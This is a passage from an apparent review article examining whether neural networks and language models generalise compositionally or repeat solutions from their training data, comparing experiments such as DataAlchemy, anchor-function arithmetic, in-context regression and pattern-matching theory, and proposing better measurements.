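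A model that writes out its steps doesn't necessarily follow them. With the string operations, step-by-step models sometimes reached the right final answer despite wrong intermediate results. With the lookup tables, where no twins exist, they got the final answer right exactly as often as they got all the working right. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that twins had given the models a shortcut to the answer.

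### Familiar functions in language models

Twins are common in real software, where programmers write the same function in many ways. Pruthi and colleagues tested Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on a task from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench in which the model reads a short program and an input and predicts the output. The benchmark contains several solutions to each programming problem, and the researchers treated the solutions to the same problem as one equivalence class.

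One experiment used nine functions with six programs each. Each version of the training set had 100,000 examples and included four of the six programs for none, five or all nine of the functions. The model was fine-tuned and then tested on programs it had not trained on. Accuracy rose substantially when the training set included other programs for the same functions, and barely rose when it didn't. Replacing the function names with random strings made no difference, so the model was not just associating names with outputs.

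The exceptions were a few functions, including one called minLength, on which the model improved without training on any version of them. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that similar functions elsewhere in the training set may have helped. They also note that real programs differ in length, structure and the libraries they use, so the experiment can't show that equivalence was the only cause. Still, a model that predicts the output of an unseen program may do so because it was trained on an equivalent function.

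The same can happen with parts of an input. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, trained transformers to produce one symbol from three. A hidden rule combines the first two symbols into an intermediate result, then combines that with the third. Different opening pairs can give the same intermediate result, and a model can learn to treat them as interchangeable. It can then answer an unseen input by swapping in a pair it has seen with the same third symbol. Chang and colleagues worked out which unseen inputs could be answered this way. On the rest, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long training lasted.

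The stubbornness metric requires a list of the sequences the model was trained on, which outsiders usually don't have for large language models. One result is that a combination missing from the examples in a test may well have occurred in the model's original training data. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this "combination leakage" in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*.

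Outsiders can search the training data of some models, such as Olmo 3, but searching for the exact wording of a test question isn't enough to rule out contamination. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on items that matched test questions in content but not in wording. At realistic rates of contamination, this could raise scores on other questions from the same benchmark as much as exact copies did. Training on items that merely resembled the questions gave no such gain.

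Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by showing the model all the data and asking for a program that reproduces it. In their task, each of four letters controls four cells of a small grid, and there are 16 examples. When each letter controlled a row, programs written by OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96 out of 100 for how well they captured the rule. When the four cells were scattered at random, the programs reproduced the examples even more accurately but scored less than 1. These programs were nearly as long as a table that lists every example with its answer. Such a table would score as well as the rule if only accuracy were measured.

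"Unseen" should mean that the task requires a new function from inputs to outputs, as Pruthi and colleagues propose, and not just a new sequence of names.

### A better way to count

This is simple to fix for small networks, because researchers have the full training list and a program that carries out every operation. Before the test, they can apply each trained sequence to each test grid and set aside the cases where one of them gives the right answer. This avoids choosing a threshold, because when two sequences agree on only some inputs, only those cases are set aside. If a network does much better on the cases set aside than on the rest, it is probably succeeding by giving familiar answers.

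On the remaining cases, the most informative figure is the familiar share of errors:

familiar share of errors = (wrong outputs that match a trained sequence) ÷ (all wrong outputs)

The published scores give only a range for the share of wrong outputs that were stubborn, because they don't show how many correct outputs were also stubborn. In the moves-only run at depth 3 with 100,000 examples, 82.2 percent of outputs were wrong, and between 71.0 and 82.2 percent were both wrong and stubborn. Stubborn outputs therefore made up between 86 and 100 percent of the errors. In the run with 1 million examples, the range is 64 to 100 percent. Both networks often fell back on familiar solutions, but the ranges overlap, so we can't tell which network did it more.

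Researchers should also record every trained sequence that each output matches, to distinguish a network that skips steps from one that defaults to a particular sequence. If an output has no exact match, they can find the nearest trained result by comparing the cells that belong to objects. This would reveal cases where the network fell back on a trained sequence but made small drawing errors. Lopsided, multicoloured objects make both comparisons clearer.

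Researchers need a baseline to show how many matches would occur anyway. Random grids are useless for this because they almost never match anything. A better control is a second network trained on a different selection of sequences from the same operations. Researchers would give both networks the same requests and compare their outputs with the list of sequences the first network trained on, leaving out any that both had trained on. If the second network matched that list just as often as the first, training on those sequences could not explain the matches.

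Finally, researchers should repeat the experiment with several random seeds and held-out combinations. They should report each seed's score as well as the average, because an average of 40 percent could come from five networks that each default about 40 percent of the time, or from two that always default and three that never do. They should not use the held-out combinations to choose which saved version of each network to test.

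## Do other controlled experiments find models repeating trained solutions?

Models also repeat trained solutions when the task involves letter strings, simple arithmetic or linear regression instead of COGITAO's grids. In each experiment, the researchers knew the whole training set, so they could compare a model's output with a particular trained solution. Some models solved the new task instead, depending on details of training that included the number of training tasks and the size of the network's starting weights.

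### Letter strings in DataAlchemy

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models from scratch on puzzles from a generator called DataAlchemy. The puzzles transform four-letter strings using two basic operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and the sequence "F1 F2", a model should write the intermediate result NCCY, name the remaining operation, F2, and then give the answer, CCYN. Such written working is usually called a chain of thought.

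The researchers defined four levels of novelty. The table gives results for the test sequence "F1 F1". An output counts as correct only if both the working and the answer are right.

| Level of novelty | Trained on | Correct on "F1 F1" |
|---|---|---|
| None | F1 F1 | 100% |
| New composition | F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | 0.01% |
| Partly new | F1 F2 | 0.00% |
| Entirely new | F2 F2 | 0.00% |

Only the second row is a clean test of composition. In the last row, the symbol F1 never appeared in training, so the model could not have learned what it meant, and a person would have failed too. The third row doesn't fit its label, which Zhao and colleagues define as a sequence with at least one untrained transformation. That row's training set included F1, but only as the first step.

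In the second row, F1 had appeared in both positions, and the models wrote the first step correctly every time but then gave the wrong answer. One model, asked to apply "F1 F1" to AAAD, correctly wrote NNNQ and named F1 as the remaining operation. But it then answered NNQN, which is the result of the trained sequence "F1 F2". The right answer was AAAD, because applying F1 twice moves each letter 26 places and restores the original string.

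Zhao and colleagues describe this as copying the most similar trained path, but they don't count how often it happened. The published accuracy of 0.01 percent on "F1 F1" is consistent with a model that always gave the "F1 F2" answer. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible strings, such as ANAN, give the same result under both, so that model would be right 0.006 percent of the time, which rounds to 0.01 percent. If it had always given the "F2 F2" answer instead, 676 strings would have matched and the score would have been 0.15 percent. Other errors could also produce 0.01 percent, so confirming the copying would require comparing the outputs.

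A model trained only on "F1 F2" went wrong earlier, in its working. Given HUSP and "F1 F1", it correctly wrote UHFC for the first step. It then named F2 instead of F1 as the next step and answered HFCU, so both its working and its answer followed the trained sequence.

A model that repeats its trained solution can still get a perfect score. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so a model trained on "F1 F2" and tested on "F2 F1" got 100 percent of the answers right but none of the working. For APPL, it should have written PPLA and then CCYN, but it followed the trained order and reached CCYN through NCCY. The stubbornness score would also be 100 percent here if it were based only on the answers.

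In a later version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues added a third transformation, F3, which gives different results depending on whether it comes before or after F2. Models trained on "F2 F3" got no answers right on "F3 F2", and the reverse test also gave zero. This supports their view that the earlier models succeeded because the two orders were equivalent. However, models trained on three of the four pairs of F2 and F3 did better than before on the fourth, getting 10.3 percent of answers right when the fourth was "F2 F2" and 9.2 percent when it was "F3 F3". Some of those right answers may be coincidences like ANAN.

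Models also kept to the length of their training examples. One model, trained only on applying F1 twice ("F1 F1"), was asked to apply F1 once to AABD. It wrote some garbled working and answered AABD, which is the result of applying F1 twice. Another model, trained on four-letter strings, gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter input.

Models can sometimes solve longer problems than those they trained on. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) trained a transformer to follow a chain of links, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The training chains needed at most four steps, but the transformer solved every test chain, including those that needed up to 11. Its training examples varied in length, while DataAlchemy's models had seen only two-step sequences. The task repeats one operation, so the experiment tests longer sequences but not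 new combinations of operations.

The closest contrast to DataAlchemy's results on new combinations comes from Pruthi and colleagues, whose step-by-step models were nearly perfect on unseen pairs of lookup tables. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) also reports that small transformers generalise on compositional data when they are trained with written-out steps. DataAlchemy's models were trained on at most three sequences, which may be too few for them to learn that the two slots in the instruction are independent.

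### A little new data, and larger models

Zhao and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on a small number of examples of the new sequence. A share of 0.015 percent was generally enough for a model to learn it quickly. If that is a share of all the strings, it is about 70 examples. Models needed fewer examples when the new sequence was closer to the trained ones.

The researchers call this a patch that slightly widens what the model has seen. That is fair for other new sequences, since learning "F2 F2" from examples doesn't show that a model could have composed it without them. But 70 examples can't supply the answers to hundreds of thousands of other strings, so to get those right, the model must have learned a rule for the sequence. It probably learned the rule so fast because it already had most of the parts.

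Sean Goedecke, a software engineer and blogger, objected in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* that the results are weak evidence about real reasoning models. He put the main model at about 600,000 parameters, which he considered too small to separate a sequence into its components. He also argued that the task is computation, because it consists of following a fixed procedure. In his view, reasoning involves choosing between approaches and changing course, which the toy format doesn't allow. Finally, he complained that Zhao and colleagues never compared the models with people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their own field.

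In the later version, Zhao and colleagues partly address the objection about model size. They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and found the same pattern of failure. They also fine-tuned two existing language models on the puzzles. Both were perfect on the sequences they were trained on, but on new compositions LLaMA3-8B got 8.5 percent right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01 percent. Both scored zero at the other two levels of novelty.

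However, these larger models were fine-tuned for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples of one narrow puzzle format. That much repetition could lead almost any model to treat the format as a fixed routine. The scores don't show what Qwen3-14B would do if someone explained the two operations in ordinary words and asked for a new combination.

Goedecke's point about computation limits what the experiment can show about reasoning in general, but it matters less for testing whether models fall back on trained solutions. Because the procedure is fixed, every trained sequence has exactly one output for a given string, so a familiar answer is easy to recognise. The comparison with people also favours them less than it might seem, because Luchins's participants kept using a formula they had practised on only a handful of problems.

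### Two candidate answers

An earlier experiment makes it unusually easy to tell whether a model composed its answer or copied one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, trained transformers on sequences of nine numbers. The numbers 1 to 4, called anchors, stand for operations: 1 means add 5, 2 means add 1, 3 means subtract 2 and 4 means subtract 8. Each sequence contains two anchors in a row, and the model has to apply them, in order, to the number just before them. The other numbers in the sequence are noise. If the sequence contains 23, 1, 2, the answer is 23 + 5 + 1 = 29.

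There are 16 ordered pairs of anchors. Additions and subtractions give the same result in either order, so the correct answer to an untrained pair would normally match the trained answer to the same pair in reverse. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues trained 14 pairs correctly, held out (4, 3), and deliberately taught the models a wrong answer for (3, 4), "subtract 6" instead of "subtract 10".

Given the held-out pair and the number 50, a model that composes the operations answers 40, while one that copies the trained pair (3, 4) answers 44. These two answers differ for every starting number, and no trained pair subtracts 10, so a composed answer can't be mistaken for one copied from a trained pair.

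Which answer the models gave depended on initialisation, the random values that a network's weights have before training. Zhang and colleagues drew these values from a normal distribution with standard deviation

(1/d)<sup>γ</sup>

where d is the number of inputs to a layer and γ sets the scale. A larger γ means smaller starting weights. In the two-layer networks that the researchers examined most closely, γ = 0.5 led to the copied answer and γ = 0.8 to the composed one. For a layer with 400 inputs, those settings give typical starting weights of about 0.05 and 0.008.

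Some of the networks with large starting weights gave the copied answer almost every time. Deep networks with still larger starting weights failed even on trained pairs with new numbers. GPT-2, a standard language-model architecture, showed the same trend when the researchers trained it on this task.

The networks that copied had combined the two anchors in their first layer without preserving their order, so later layers received almost the same representation for (3, 4) and (4, 3). Such a network has to learn ten unordered pairs. The networks that composed had combined the number with each anchor separately, which requires learning only four operations.

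For each of the two answers, Zhang and colleagues took the highest accuracy among nine learning rates and then averaged over three random seeds. The scores therefore show what each setting makes possible more than how a typical run performs, and the figures for "copied" and "composed" at the same setting may come from different runs. The experiment also has only one held-out pair, a weakness it shares with COGITAO's test of "move up, then rotate".

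The copied answer may not be a mistake. In every other case in the training data, reversing the anchors leaves the answer unchanged, so a careful person might conclude that (4, 3) also means "subtract 6". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the held-out pair has no natural target. They measure which rule a network follows and leave open whether it should follow the other.

### Counting tasks by the thousand

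A model trained on so few sequences or pairs might repeat a solution simply because it has seen little else. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) could test this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* because they varied the number of training tasks from a handful to about a million.

Each of their tasks is a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. The model sees up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs, **x**, and a result, y. The result is the sum of each input times its matching hidden number, plus some noise. The model must predict each result from the examples before it. Working out the task from the prompt in this way, with no change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning.

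Raventós and colleagues compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The first knows only the M training tasks. It checks how well each one fits the examples in the prompt and takes a weighted average:

**ŵ** = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> **w**<sub>i</sub>, with p<sub>i</sub> proportional to exp(−(squared error of task i on the examples) ÷ 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The second predictor is ridge regression, which estimates the hidden numbers from the examples without any list of tasks:

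**ŵ** = (X<sup>T</sup>X + σ²I)<sup>−1</sup>X<sup>T</sup>**y**

Here X holds the example inputs, **y** their results, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose, in a one-dimensional version, that the training tasks were lines through the origin with slopes of 1 and 3, and the prompt contains points from a line with slope 5. The first predictor settles on 3, the trained slope that fits best, while ridge regression gets close to 5. The researchers measured how far the transformer's predictions were from each predictor's by averaging the squared difference and dividing by the number of dimensions (eight in the main experiments).

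With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the predictor based only on those tasks. It did as well as possible on trained tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, the transformer moved toward ridge regression much faster than that predictor did.

Raventós and colleagues report a much higher threshold, between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, at which the effect of extra training data reverses. From about a thousand tasks up to the threshold, training on more examples of each task moved the transformer away from ridge regression and toward a predictor based only on the trained tasks. Above the threshold, more examples of each task moved the transformer closer to ridge regression, and it solved new tasks almost optimally.

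This is surprising because a model could still have lowered its training error by specialising in the trained tasks. The transformer had many chances to learn them individually, since the standard training run with 32,768 tasks contained nearly 4,000 sequences for each one.

The threshold varies with the size of the model and the number of dimensions. A smaller transformer crossed it between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. When the researchers raised the number of dimensions from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time, to about 65,000 tasks. That is slow growth compared with how quickly the range of possible tasks expands with each added dimension. The number of tasks needed for language is unknown, because there is no agreed way to divide a large collection of text into tasks.

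### Longer training and the drift back

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to two more problems and put both distances on one scale. In one problem, urns hold different proportions of coloured balls, and the model is given a series of draws and predicts the next. A memorising predictor, M, estimates which of the urns used in training the draws probably came from, while a generalising predictor, G, relies on the counts in the draws. The other problem is a classification task in which the model labels an item that also appears, with its label, earlier in the prompt.

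If d(h, G) is the distance between the model's predictions and those of the generalising predictor, and d(h, M) the distance to the memorising one, then the relative distance is

d<sub>rel</sub> = (r + 1) ÷ 2, where r = (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) ÷ d(G, M)

A model scores 0 if it matches the generalising predictor (G) and 1 if it matches the memorising predictor (M). For example, if G and M are 4 units apart, a model 3 units from G and 1 unit from M scores 0.75.

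In all three problems, training on more tasks moved the models toward the generalising predictor. With an intermediate number of tasks, the models first approached that predictor, then drifted toward the memorising one as training continued. Testing the same model early and late in training could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether it falls back on trained tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues also question the conclusion by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, further training only brings a transformer closer to ridge regression. In the urn problem, they found a slow drift toward memorising even with many tasks, and the time before a model crossed over grew faster than the number of tasks. They accept that this time might become infinite once there are so many tasks that the two predictors give nearly the same output. The disagreement may therefore have little practical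 effect when there are that many tasks, and part of it could come from the difference between urns and regression.

In these experiments, networks with wider layers memorised more and generalised less. Raventós and colleagues had also found that enlarging their small transformer raised its threshold. Neither result means that bigger models are worse at new tasks overall, because developers usually train bigger models on more varied data.

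The drift is not always an error, because the memorising predictor predicts better on trained tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their mathematical account of the drift only to trained tasks. Defaulting can be seen only when the prompt comes from a new task, a case that Raventós and colleagues measured directly.

### What each measurement can detect

The four measurements treat an output differently when it is neither right nor familiar.

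| Measurement | Output compared with | Output that matches nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Stubbornness (COGITAO) | every trained sequence | counts as not stubborn |
| Exact match (DataAlchemy) | the right output only | scores zero, like a familiar answer |
| Two candidate answers (anchor functions) | the composed answer and one trained pair's answer | scores zero on both |
| Relative distance (regression, urns) | two ideal predictors | can score 0.5 |

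Exact match is the weakest of these measures for studying defaulting. In DataAlchemy, the evidence that models repeat trained solutions comes from printed examples and from the separate scores for working and answers. Zhao and colleagues could easily have calculated stubbornness, because they would have had to check at most three trained sequences for each model in the main tests.

The two-answer comparison never counts a correct answer as familiar, which avoids the main problem with the stubbornness measure. But it checks for only one familiar answer. If a model answered (4, 3) with "subtract 4", the result of the trained pair (3, 3), it would score zero on both candidates, but the stubbornness measure would count the answer as familiar.

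Relative distance handles near misses best, because a slightly wrong prediction barely changes it, whereas one wrong cell is enough to hide a familiar answer in COGITAO. However, a score of 0.5 can mean either that the model is halfway between the two predictors or that it is equally far from both and resembles neither. Wurgaft and colleagues also report the absolute distances, which distinguish these cases. The score becomes unreliable when there are very many tasks, because the formula divides by the gap between the predictors, which shrinks as tasks are added. Equivalent sequences cause a similar problem for stubbornness.

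Measuring relative distance, like measuring stubbornness, requires a complete list of training tasks. The two-answer comparison is easier to use on large language models because it needs only a problem whose familiar answer the model has almost certainly learned, and a changed version with a different answer.

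## Why would a model repeat a trained solution?

A network that has learned "move up" and "rotate" could in principle combine the two, and some models do combine what they have learned. A model that repeats a trained solution may have found a simpler rule that fits its training data, or stored pieces of old answers. The training data may also not determine the right answer for the new case, or the model may never have represented the two operations separately. Each of these causes would lower accuracy on new combinations, but they should lead to different wrong answers.

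### A simpler rule that fits

Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the examples, and any rule that produces the match will do. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a rule a "shortcut" if it works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change. In the paper's demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the shapes were no longer tied to those positions. It had learned to use position instead of shape, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule.

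In one experiment from COGITAO's new-pair test, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained networks on "move up" (T), "rotate" (R), "mirror" (M) and their pairs, but held out the pair of T and R in both orders. Two different rules fit all the training examples.

| Code | Apply every letter in order | Skip T whenever R is present |
|---|---|---|
| T | moved up | moved up |
| R | rotated | rotated |
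| M | mirrored | mirrored |
| T M or M T | moved up and mirrored | moved up and mirrored |
| R M | rotated, then mirrored | rotated, then mirrored |
| M R | mirrored, then rotated | mirrored, then rotated |
| T R (new) | moved up and rotated | rotated only |

The rule on the right might be easier for a network to learn, even though it looks contrived. When R is present in training, the output otherwise depends only on whether M comes before it, after it or not at all. A network that detects M and treats anything else as a blank makes no training errors. Given "T R", it treats T as a blank and produces a perfect rotation. The opposite rule, skipping R whenever T is present, fits the training data just as well and produces a perfect move up.

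A shortcut can also explain the error in DataAlchemy, where a model asked for "F1 F1" correctly named F1 as the second operation but applied F2. F2 always followed F1 in the training data, so always applying F2 after F1 would never have caused a mistake during training. The model could learn to copy the name of the next operation from the prompt without learning to apply that operation.

The weakness of this explanation is that too many rules fit the training data. Geirhos and colleagues list three that would separate the stars from the moons in their training images: shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Which rule a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into its architecture and training method. A convolutional network, for example, could not have learned the position rule. Without knowing these biases, researchers could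 cite almost any error as evidence of a shortcut after the fact.

### Shortcuts and memorisation leave different errors

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) give part of the explanation in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* They analysed kernel models, simplified stand-ins for neural networks in which training changes only the final weights and leaves the internal features fixed. They proved that, given a new combination, such a model can only add up values it has attached to the components and partial combinations seen in training. They also identified two ways this goes wrong and looked for both in real networks.

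One reason is a shortcut bias. In the task that exposes it, each input has a context and two features. Feature 1 decides the category in context 1, and feature 2 decides it in context 2. The hardest version withholds every combination in which feature 1 indicates category 2 and feature 2 indicates category 1. In the remaining combinations, the correct category matches the context number two-thirds of the time, so a model can do fairly well by looking only at the context and memorising the exceptions. Relying on the context gives the wrong category for every withheld combination.

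Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers were trained on versions of this task made from photographs or handwritten digits. All did worse than chance on the withheld combinations. They did better than chance on easier versions, which withhold fewer combinations and so make the context less informative. A network that had learned nothing useful would get about half right, so a score well below half suggests that the network was following a rule that no longer worked.

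Lippl and Stachenfeld call the other failure a memorisation leak. Here each of two pictures stands for a number, and the model has to output the sum. For a new pair with values v<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>2</sub>, the kernel model outputs

m(v<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub>), with m = pS ÷ (1 + (p − 2)S)

where p is the number of values that the training data pair with every other value, and S measures how strongly the model represents each picture on its own. S is at most one half, and m equals 1 only at that maximum. If p = 1 and S = 0.4, then m is two-thirds, and the model answers 4 when asked to add 3 and 3. During training, it attached part of each sum to that particular pair of pictures, and a new pair has no such store to draw on.

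The real networks' answers were also too small by a roughly constant factor. As the theory predicts, this shrinkage generally decreased when the training set covered more values. It also decreased when the researchers put the two pictures further apart, which made the convolutional networks represent them more separately.

So a model can memorise its training data without repeating any of it. The shortcut is much closer to defaulting than the leak is, because it produces a clean answer to a simpler question rather than a diluted version of the right answer. The comparison with COGITAO is limited because a network that picks one of ten colours for each cell can't output a fraction of a colour, and nobody has worked out what a memorisation leak would look like on a grid.

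### Matching pieces of old calculations

Models may also reuse fragments of calculations they saw in training. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Faith and Fate* on long multiplication, logic puzzles and a number-selection problem, using the now long-outdated GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They drew each problem as a graph of intermediate values, so that 7 × 49 breaks down into 7 × 9, 7 × 4, a carry and a sum. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on problems like those it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on calculations with wider or deeper graphs.

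Dziri and colleagues found that the pieces of a model's calculation had appeared in the training data much more often when its final answer was right than when it was wrong. They took this as a sign that models match pieces of old calculations instead of following a general procedure. But they counted pieces of the working that the model itself produced. If a match requires the same values, as it appears to, a wrong step such as 7 × 9 = 61 can never match, because the training data contain only correct steps. The working behind wrong answers would then contain more unfamiliar pieces whether or not the model was matching old calculations.

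Dziri and colleagues looked at a model's correct final answers to multiplications of a four-digit number by a two-digit one, a size they describe as unseen in training. In 82.3 percent of these cases, the working contained at least one error. A model that relied on its working would rarely have got those problems right, and the researchers suspect that the model had memorised many questions and answers during its original training.

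Dziri and colleagues also argue that errors accumulate. If each step has a 5 percent chance of going wrong and later steps never correct the error, a ten-step calculation is right only about 60 percent of the time. Such errors can explain why long problems are hard, but they would produce many different wrong answers, so they can't explain why half or more of a network's outputs exactly match the results of a few trained sequences.

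### How far substitution can take a model

Chang and colleagues gave "pattern matching" a definition precise enough to predict, before any testing, which new inputs a model should be able to handle. Their main task, in which a model produces one symbol from three, can be written as

t = f<sub>2</sub>(f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>), x<sub>3</sub>)

Both functions are random tables, so there is no arithmetic or symmetry to exploit, and the model never sees the intermediate result f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>). Suppose the training data include these five answers:

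| Opening pair | Followed by 9 | Followed by 1 | Followed by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 5, 2 | 4 | 8 | not in training |

The two opening pairs lead to the same answer in both of the contexts they share, so a model might treat them as interchangeable and fill the empty cell with 5. Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and lead to the same answer in all of them. The two pairs meet this definition with k = 2. The k-coverage of a training set is every possible input that can be reached from a training example through a series of swaps between equivalent fragments. A model that relies only on such swaps can be reliable only on inputs within the k-coverage.

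The researchers tested this with GPT-2-style transformers, 50 symbols and 10,000 training examples. The main test set used new combinations of table entries that had each appeared in training. All of these inputs were within the coverage if a single shared context counts as enough evidence, but in practice the models needed more. Accuracy rose with the number of shared contexts, and for inputs with few of them it improved only slowly over 50,000 passes through the data.

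Accuracy outside the coverage was bound to be at chance, because each of those test inputs depended on at least one random table entry that never appeared in training, and no learner could have known it. Inside the coverage, accuracy rose with the number of shared contexts, which is better evidence for the theory.

The network's internal representations showed the same pattern. Opening pairs with the same intermediate result formed groups with similar representations, and the groups were tighter where there was more evidence. Chang and colleagues subtracted the average similarity between groups from the average similarity within them. The difference was 0.28 for inputs with fewer than three shared contexts, 0.50 for those with more than three, and zero outside the coverage. Experiments that altered these representations confirmed that the model was using them.

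Chang and colleagues also proved how much training data a learner of this kind needs. For n symbols, leaving aside slowly growing factors, the number of examples has to grow in proportion to

n<sup>c</sup>, with c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

If the learner needs two shared contexts, the predicted exponent c is 2.25, close to the measured 2.26. At the measured value, doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data required by about 4.8, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold. The exponent barely changed between models of 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so for tasks like this one, a larger model does not make up for a lack of varied examples. Writing out the intermediate results did reduce the data required, lowering the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76 in a three-step version of the task.

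The theory also predicted a failure that nobody had described before. In a modified task, the second symbol feeds into both steps, so two opening pairs with the same intermediate result behave alike only if they also share that symbol, which makes swaps much rarer. As predicted, the transformers failed to master the new combinations under the standard training procedure, even with 50,000 training examples of about 61,000 possible. After 36,000 passes through the data, one model reached 96 percent accuracy, but it had learned a separate version of each intermediate result for each value of the second symbol. Writing out the intermediate result helped but did not fully solve the problem.

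These ideas apply only partly to COGITAO, where almost no grid appears twice. A model that could only swap exact inputs would therefore fail on new grids, even with trained sequences. Yet one run of Grid-TF, the transformer adapted to grids, got 99.8 percent of such cases right. It must have learned something that holds for any shape, which Chang and colleagues would count as a different mechanism from pattern matching. It is still unclear why the network generalises so well across grids but so badly across codes. One reason may be that it saw 100,000 or more different grids but only about ten codes.

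The theory also does little to explain why a model would give familiar answers. A model that relies on swaps has no basis for any answer outside its coverage, so it should be expected to fail there, but the theory gives no reason why it would copy a trained result exactly.

### When the data leave the answer open

Marking a model's answer wrong assumes that the training data pointed to the right one. Geiger, Cases and colleagues argue in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that a test of generalisation is fair only if the model has received enough data to support the generalisation being tested. They defined this formally and built artificial datasets that provably meet the definition, where the task is to work out how the meanings of two sentences are related. One of DataAlchemy's tests is unfair by this standard because it uses a symbol that never appeared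 in training.

One of COGITAO's settings is unfair in a less obvious way. When the networks trained only on pairs, the list for T, R and M seems to have been "T M", "M T", "R M" and "R M" reversed, with "T R" held out. Suppose a network correctly assumes that each letter stands for one operation and that it should carry them out in order. It could still settle on the wrong meanings:

| Letter | Intended meaning | Another meaning that fits |
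|---|---|---|
| T | move up one cell | do nothing |
| M | mirror | mirror and move up one cell |
| R | rotate | rotate and move down one cell |

Under the second set of meanings, "T M" still moves the shape up and mirrors it. In "R M" and "M R", the moves up and down cancel, so the shape stays in place as it should. The outputs for all four training pairs are therefore correct. But "T R" rotates the shape and moves it down one cell instead of up. This network would be perfectly compositional but score zero on the held-out pair.

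A preference for simple meanings would favour the intended ones, and a few examples of single operations would show what each letter means. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues in effect tested this in another setting, which adds the single operations to the training list. Adding them did not improve accuracy on the new pairs, so ambiguity about what each letter means can't be the main reason for the failures.

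Training data is also ambiguous in a more basic way, because no finite set of examples can rule out an exception. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included an exception in their arithmetic task, so the composed answer and the copied one were both reasonable. In COGITAO, nothing in the training data suggests that letters change their meaning. Skipping "move up" when "rotate" is also present is consistent with the examples, but a person who knew what the letters meant would have no reason to do it.

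### Pairs stored as single units

A network might also repeat a trained solution because it doesn't represent "move up" and "rotate" as separate operations it can combine. It could store each trained code as a unit, as a traveller can use a foreign phrase without knowing what each word means. The clearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose copying networks had merged the two operations in their first layer and lost the information about their order. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) uses the same kind of task to distinguish composable rules from memorised input-output pairs.

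Even a network that has learned the operations separately may be unable to use them at every step. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) examined transformers that learned to chain two facts, such as who directed a film and where that person was born. The ability appeared through grokking, a sudden improvement on new cases long after a model has fitted its training data. The lower layers stored facts for the first step, and the upper layers stored separate copies for the second step. Training encouraged the model to store a fact in the upper layers only if the fact had served as a second step in the training data, so the model failed on chains that needed any other fact there.

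*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) tested such models by teaching them new facts. The models could often use a new fact in the first step and then complete the second with a fact learned earlier. When the second step required a new fact, they found the right intermediate result but failed to complete that step. Some models that had scored as well as the others on the original test memorised the new facts without learning to combine them at all.

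This explanation fits COGITAO's depth-3 tests, where no operation had come third in training, but it doesn't fit the tests on new pairs of operations. Training had included rotation as a second step, in "mirror, then rotate", and moving up as a first step, in "move up, then mirror". The looped transformer also sends the grid through the same layers repeatedly, so anything it can do on one pass should be available on the next. It still got only 0.1 percent of the new pairs right.

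Other networks do develop parts that they can recombine. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small transformer learned to do sums in which variables stand for some of the numbers. One part of the network looked up each variable's value and another did the addition. The researchers traced the network's success on new kinds of problems to how these two parts worked together.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) withheld pairs of logical operations from training, one pair at a time. A program that copied the answer from the most similar training examples scored zero on all 49 pairs, and so did a simple neural network. A transformer generalised to withheld pairs, so it can't have been copying from the most similar examples. Simple classifiers could identify the first operation from the transformer's internal activity 49 to 71 percent of the time and the second 83 to 85 percent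 of the time, which suggests that it represented the two operations at least partly separately.

What a model sees just before a task may also matter. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave transformers a task that applies one exponential function to the result of another. Models whose prompts first showed each function alone differed noticeably from the others in whether the intermediate values could be read from their internal activity.

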